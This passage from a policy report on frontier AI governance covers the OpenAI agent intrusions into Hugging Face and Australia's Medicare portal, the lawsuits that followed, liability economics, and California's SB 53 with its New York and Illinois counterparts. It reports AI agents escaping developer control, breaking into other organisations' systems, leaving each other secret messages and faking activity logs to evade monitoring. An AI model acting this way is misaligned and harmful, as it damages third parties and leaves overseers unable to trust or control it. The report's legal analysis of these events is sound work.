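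Britain produced another voluntary agreement in early December 2026. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, then drafted the text. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories.

In the ten broad Dumfries House Principles, developers commit to making AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control of it and protecting the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. Google DeepMind's chairman, Demis Hassabis, used the occasion to argue against building fully autonomous or conscious AI to which people might lose control. The King acknowledged that the negotiations had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

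The legal force of the principles is unclear. They are also much vaguer than the accord, which at least calls for companies to hire an auditor. Two developers could disagree completely about whether to publish a model's weights, and each could believe it was being prudent. Microsoft's signature is perhaps the most interesting, since the company had not joined the accord and was asking that same month for a law to make government testing compulsory.

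## OpenAI's agent breaches and enforcement through the courts

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. No federal regulator had the job of deciding whether a frontier developer had been careless and what the developer should do in response. State attorneys general and nonprofits went to court instead, mostly using laws that long predated such agents.

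### The intrusions and the delays in disclosure

The largest known attack hit Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that draws heavily on OpenAI's technical report. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part and gained administrative access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours.

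OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, ten days after it ended. By 29 July, Hugging Face, the victim, had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI, the company responsible, had published only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, along with an independent report it had commissioned from METR.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Australia waited longer to be told, and its government heard about the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts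 that reveal delays within the government too, which may partly explain why the public did not find out sooner.

The total number of incidents is uncertain. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Both figures could be right, because an agent can escape its developer's control without entering anyone else's system, but outsiders can't check either figure without OpenAI's records.

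### The consequences outside court

The quickest consequences came from OpenAI itself, which paused some of its training twice, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and wrote a framework for disclosing later incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict the company. But by OpenAI's own dates, the pause began on 20 September, eight days before Florida's request, so the request can't have caused it.

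There was also a commercial cost, which Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put in the millions of dollars by early August. Even $10 million would be only about 0.15% of OpenAI's reported revenue for one quarter of 2026, which is a weak deterrent if it is roughly the whole reputational penalty.

No federal agency had announced a sanction by early December. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Axios reported that the FTC had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The investigation may still lead to a penalty.

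Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026) reports that the agents might also have compromised three other Australian government systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). By November, Information Age was reporting plans for an Australian crackdown on AI. New rules might prevent another breach, but the government's main public response to this one was to complain to the company.

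American states moved faster than the federal government. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California issued one at the end of September.

### Four lawsuits

Four lawsuits bear most directly on frontier development. All of them were at an early stage in December 2026, with no reported ruling.

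| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | 1 June; request for an injunction 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors; fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September | California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws | An order against further unauthorised access |
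| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | 12 November | California's unfair-competition law, public nuisance | A halt to new frontier models at five companies |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | California's unfair-competition law, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, fines of $2,500 per violation |

LASST, a legal nonprofit, brought the suit most closely tied to the Hugging Face attack. The suit is not a class action and seeks no damages. California's computer-crime law forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computer without permission. A separate statute, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to the METR report, some agents described their conduct as unethical in their recorded reasoning. A court would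 have to decide whether that reasoning is evidence of what the company knew. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff noticed beforehand would be more conventional, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint also relies on it.

LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's more plausible. Still, it is odd that a bystander had to bring the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but had structural reasons not to act. One possible reason is that companies in the same industry need each other's business. OpenAI, for instance, distributes its open-weight models through Hugging Face.

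Florida's case began with harm to ChatGPT's users, and the state added the agents' intrusions when it asked for a temporary injunction. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the Florida Attorney General's complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". Personal liability could be a strong deterrent, because an executive can't as easily treat a judgment against himself as a business expense. Temporary injunctions are meant to be fast, but Florida's request was still pending more than six weeks later.

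California and the nonprofits both allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as clean air or safe roads. The claim suits this problem because a court can order the defendant to stop a danger before it injures anyone in particular. Judges disagree about how broadly it applies. Californian courts used this theory to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid sales.

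The nonprofits' suit seeks the broadest remedy and has the weakest legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. One is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, which existing law plainly covers. Another is developing artificial general intelligence, which no American statute forbids. A judge might order a company to keep its agents out of other people's networks, but would probably hesitate to shut down an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate.

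The complaint quotes the companies' leaders as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly. This could make executives more reluctant to discuss risks in public. Companies may also be sued for slowing down together. Another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development.

### Promises as evidence of negligence

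To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused it harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. If a precaution costs *B*, and would prevent a loss of size *L* that otherwise has probability *P*, then leaving it out is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra week of securing a test environment costs $5 million and removes a 10% chance of a $100 million intrusion. The expected loss is $10 million, so a careful company would have spent the week. But a court rarely knows the probability of harm, especially for a new kind of model. Published promises can help a plaintiff here, because a company that wrote in its safety framework that a precaution was necessary can't easily argue later that nobody would have thought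 of it.

An industry can't avoid liability by promising very little either. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios. Few tugs had them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. Whether an AI developer has a safety framework therefore doesn't settle whether it took reasonable care.

California's complaint makes a similar argument under different laws. It alleges that OpenAI flouted its own policies, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. LASST's complaint says that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the attack. If this is right, OpenAI will find it hard to call the attack a complete surprise. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out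 over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

If complaints use promises this way, lawyers may advise other developers to replace "we will" with "we may" throughout their frameworks. Much of the evidence against OpenAI also came from its own reports, so a company that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes the results gives its opponents evidence to use against it. Courts can partly address these problems, because a plaintiff whose case gets past the early stages can usually demand internal documents. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A judge, unlike an embedded evaluator or a journalist, can order fuller answers.

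### Deception and fines

A false safety promise is itself a breach of consumer-protection law. The attorney general doesn't need to show that a particular customer lost money, only that the company misled the public. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive because the company was developing models that cheated, hid their misbehaviour from monitors and attacked third parties.

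How much this costs OpenAI depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, California's fines would come to $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes at its reported rate of revenue. If it instead counted each of a million Californians who had relied on a misleading statement, the fines could reach $2.5 billion. *F* in the deterrence condition could therefore be trivial or enormous for the same breach. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which would reduce *g* directly.

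Deception law punishes companies whose conduct doesn't match their statements, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Z.AI admitted that it could not control GLM-5.3 after release, which is hard to call deceptive, however dangerous the model. California had a stronger tool in OpenAI's 2025 corporate restructuring. According to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state approved the restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can't revise that commitment alone. But states can't get similar commitments from most developers this way, because most will never need a state's permission to restructure.

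### Statements to investors

Securities law works similarly for companies that sell shares to the public. They must file a detailed description of their business and risks, and buyers can sue over an important false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic took on this duty when it sold shares in November 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June that OpenAI was expected to file for an offering within weeks. None of the four lawsuits above is based on securities law.

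Damages in investor lawsuits could be much larger than consumer fines. If a company worth $500 billion concealed a serious breach and its shares fell by 4% when the news came out, investors would lose $20 billion and have a strong incentive to sue. That risk gives executives a reason to find out about breaches and disclose them. Investors can rarely base a successful claim on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", because courts treat them as salesmanship.

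However, securities law protects investors from undisclosed risks and does not directly protect the people whose computers an agent attacks. If a company warns shareholders that its agents may break into other networks, and they accept that risk for the profits, the company has not deceived them, but the owners of those networks are still harmed.

### Tracing the harm to a developer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running a test that OpenAI had set up on its own computers. OpenAI admitted the attack, has assets and does business in California. That makes it about as easy to sue as a defendant can be, but the cases are still slow and uncertain.

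Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing, and uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital would first have to find out which model the attacker used. It would then have to persuade a court that the developer is liable for a criminal's deliberate act, and that the attack would not have happened without the model. If three other public models could have been used for the same attack, the developer would argue that releasing its own made no difference. This is the argument from marginal risk again, and it can protect every developer in court because each can point to the others' models. If the developer is Chinese, the hospital would also need a court with jurisdiction over it and a way to collect damages.

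Each step lowers *p*, the chance that the charge sticks. The following numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the chance falls:

| Step | Developer's own agent | Misuse of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the attack to the model | 80% | 30% |
| Proving that the developer is responsible | 90% | 30% |
| Jurisdiction and payment | 90% | 20% |
| All three | 65% | 1.8% |

The developer would expect to pay about $650 million if its own agent caused $1 billion in harm, and $18 million if someone misused its weights to cause the same amount. Releasing the weights would therefore be worth the legal risk if the release earned the developer $50 million.

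LASST sued quickly, 80 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, but a trial could take years. By then, several newer generations of open-weight models will probably be available for download. An injunction can come earlier, but it binds only the parties to the case. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five American developers would stop, but Moonshot and Z.AI, which are not defendants, could keep publishing weights.

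### What insurers can add

Liability insurance can give a developer a yearly financial reason to be careful, even if a disaster never reaches court. An insurer that expects a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion claim has to charge at least $10 million a year. If better security halves that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $5 million. American boiler insurers worked this way from the 1860s, inspecting their customers' factories because they had to pay for explosions.

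Boiler insurers could learn from frequent accidents across many similar boilers, but AI insurers have few large developers, models that change every few months and hardly any claims. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they have to charge both about the same, and the careful developer loses its discount. An insurer might require audits before it offers cover, which would improve detection, but a developer that dislikes the terms can go uninsured unless the law requires cover.

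Insurance cover also has limits. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the premium reflects only the first $500 million of a $50 billion disaster. The rest falls on the developer until its money runs out, and then on the victims. Ordinary insurance therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not remove it. California law also forbids insurers to cover wilful acts, so a company found to have caused harm deliberately could lose its cover.

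### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. The statute that LASST invokes is weaker, because it only removes the defense that the AI acted alone.

The main argument for strict liability is that courts are bad at judging whether the developer of a new technology took enough care. Under negligence, a developer has reason to take precautions that a judge will notice, such as hiring more security staff, and less reason to change its training methods in ways that outsiders can't assess. Under strict liability, it benefits from any measure that reduces harm, even one that outsiders don't understand. It would also have to consider whether an especially risky experiment was worth running, which negligence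 cases seldom address.

Strict liability alone wouldn't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals such a risk. Suppose that each year a line of research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and a 1 in 10 chance of causing an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The expected catastrophic harm is $100 million a year. Intrusions would happen about once a decade, so to make the developer pay for that expected harm, a court would have to add about $1 billion to the damages for each one.

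However, these probabilities are guesses, and a jury would be multiplying them by a trillion dollars. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely exceed about nine times the compensation. If an intrusion cost the victim $10 million, a punitive award of $1 billion would be a hundred times the compensation.

The main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. If a model helps researchers find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients, but the developer would pay for all the harm the model did. Developers might therefore hold back useful products, and small developers might leave the market because they couldn't afford insurance. This is a serious objection to making a developer pay for everything its customers do, but it is much weaker when a developer's own agents damage a stranger's computers during a private test.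 The stranger got nothing from the test and couldn't make it safer, while OpenAI chose the model, the environment and the date.

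## California's frontier AI law and its followers

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI are asking judges to apply older laws to a new kind of accident, but California also has a law written specifically for frontier developers. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and is then legally required to follow it. New York and Illinois have since copied much of the law.

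The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to putting it into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The guide describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad policy if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. One of the guide's contributors now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

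### What SB 53 requires

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has to do much more:

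- **Framework.** It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **Transparency report.** By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months.
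- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

Smaller frontier developers owe a much shorter transparency report, and they also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. But the state does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. When Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 could require Anthropic to publish and justify the change, but not to keep the promise.

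The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. This rules out one version of the argument from marginal risk, although a company can still write another version into its framework.

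Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
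3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under the law, the theft of a model's weights is not a reportable incident until someone has been hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. This is a serious omission in a law meant to give early warning, because the weights may have spread widely by then.

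SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers without such duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

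Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that the maximum was previously $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

### A release that breaks the framework

Suppose a large developer promises not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon unless its filters stop 95% of testers' attempts to get that help. The developer's next model can give that help and its filters stop only 70% of attempts, but the developer releases it anyway.

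The attorney general would start with the framework and the transparency report. If the report gives the true figure, the company has documented its own breach. If it gives 95%, the company has also made a false statement, but someone has to reveal the true figure, which a member of the safety team could do with legal protection. The company must also keep unredacted copies of any redacted documents for five years, so a court could demand them later.

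The company would not have to file an incident report, because releasing a model with weak filters isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law also gives officials no right to enter the company, read its test logs or try the model before release.

The attorney general could claim that the company had failed to follow its framework, had published a deficient report and had misled the public. If a court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The company's easiest defense would be to lower the standard in its framework from 95% to 70% the day before the release. It could then argue that it had complied, and it would have 30 days to publish the change. A judge might well reject an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

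The state could not use SB 53 to stop the release. It could ask a court for an order under California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. The order might take a closed model off the market, but it would come too late if the company had already published the weights.

### The penalty against the gain

SB 53 adds at most $1 million per violation to *F*, the penalty in the deterrence condition. In the earlier invented example, an early release was worth $200 million, so the fine is 0.5% of the gain even if the company is certain to pay it. The state would have to prove 200 violations to match the gain, or 800 if it had only a one in four chance of success. At its reported rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes.

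The law can still matter because it affects *p*, the chance of getting caught. In the same example, exposure would cost the company $300 million in lost customers and staff, but outsiders had only a 25% chance of finding out. With the fine added, the company is deterred when

*p* > 200 / (300 + 1), or about 66.4%

Without the fine, the figure would be 66.7%, so the fine makes almost no difference. Raising the chance of exposure from 25% to around two in three could change the decision. SB 53 has to do this through its reports, its ban on false statements and its whistleblowers, and the evidence from its first year isn't encouraging.

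### The first year

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the company's "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards.

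OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

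The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing, because a company that explains its rule only when applying it can nearly always do so in its own favour. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court would have to decide what the framework meant and perhaps how autonomous the model was. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not help OpenAI on the main allegation, since it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

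The law's reporting rules didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local). No one had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

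The statute's exception for evaluations is narrower than that. It covers deception only in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. METR's investigators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that this was reportable deception of the developer, but would also have to prove that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state has not taken this view. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

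At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't check by requesting incident reports or summaries about internal use, because both are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an agent that escapes its test environment without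 touching anyone else's data, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but that the rules might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Most start-ups would be exempt if the new duties used the $500 million revenue threshold.

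The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and on 30 September called his office's scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His November lawsuit relied on older laws, which don't require the attack to have been a reportable incident. By early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both laws use California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk.

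| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

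The attorney general enforces the law in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law, like New York's, gives private citizens no right to sue under it. If a company broke the same promise in all three states, the penalties could total $3 million for the first offence and $7 million for each later one, both far below the $200 million in the example.

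New York's main addition is a regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. The office can write rules, which could matter a lot. New York's statute requires frameworks to describe a company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, and the office could use its rules to define how much detail is enough.

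A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models, so the requirement isn't a safety licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file one.

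Illinois's audit requirement is the bigger change. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, including by following its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and reports any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

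In the hypothetical release above, an auditor would probably find the 70% figure without a whistleblower. Customers and rivals could also react to what is published, which the White House Accord doesn't guarantee. But the auditor, like the accord's, would judge the company's safeguards only by the company's own standard. The audit is also yearly, so an auditor might discover a dangerous release only after open-weight developers had matched the model.

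An auditor with legal rights might be able to do more than METR could when it investigated OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to events in an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one of the attackers (The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

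California has begun building a supply of outside AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a scheme to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. Newsom also signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These measures should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but developers can still choose not to use one.

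### Is a self-written rule worth enforcing?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group's main objection is that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law creates no dedicated regulator and doesn't require a company to be able to shut a model down.

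In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Defenders of the lighter approach argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a filter's required success rate into a statute, since testers' methods may change within months, but it hardly counts against inspections, because an inspector can check whatever the company currently promises.

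Like deception law, enforcing rules that companies write for themselves rewards vague promises. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it learns about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The verification part of "trust but verify" is therefore less developed than the trust part.

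### Fifty states and one Congress

Large developers must now follow three states' rules and may soon have to follow more. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description seems closer to the truth for now, because the definitions match and a company that reports within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit will meet most of the other states' requirements too. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so leaving them would be expensive. The case for calling the laws a patchwork would be stronger if regulators began to interpret the same words differently or if other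 states adopted conflicting rules.

The federal government could end the patchwork of state AI laws by overriding them. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Several drafts circulating in Congress would override at least some state AI laws.

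SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's federal contract. California can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, and New York's law has a similar provision. Illinois is stricter, according to Wilson Sonsini, because developers can follow a federal standard instead only if it also matches the state's rules on risk assessment and independent audits.

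The effect of a federal override on oversight depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with inspections and the power to block model releases would provide much stronger oversight than SB 53. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, safety frameworks would again be voluntary promises, with no specific legal penalty for breaking them. Supporters of a single national rule are right that frontier AI isn't a local matter, but that is a reason to pass a good federal law before removing the state ones.

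### Foreign and open-weight developers

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or open weights. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify, so a covered developer must publish a transparency report when it posts weights. However, the developer can publish the report with the weights, which leaves nobody time to act on it before the release.

Many open-weight developers may fall below the thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A hypothetical model with 40 billion such parameters and 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of California's threshold. Later reinforcement learning would add to the total. Distillation makes the threshold easier to avoid, because the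 statute doesn't require developers to count the computing power that someone else used to train the stronger model.

The legislature recognised part of this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It could suggest a test based on capability instead of computing power, but a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied to a model until it had tested the model.

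Even with better thresholds, a state needs a way to enforce its law against the developer. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and a copy of GLM-5.3 on a server in Manhattan might count. But if Z.AI were a large frontier developer and refused to register or pay, New York would have to find assets it could seize. A company that only posts weights from Beijing has much less to lose than one that sells to American customers through its own service.

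Wiener told Mission Local that it was too late to contain the technology, since anyone can download and alter countless open models, many from overseas. In early September, he and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called on leading AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

The laws don't cover the people who modify those models either. California counts a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations in their own training. Someone who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing harmful requests needs only a tiny fraction of that, so the law doesn't require them to publish a framework or report incidents.

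## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can examine a model and order it off the market, which SB 53 gives California no right to do. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission couldn't punish developers for breaches until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcing the rules.

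### What developers have to do

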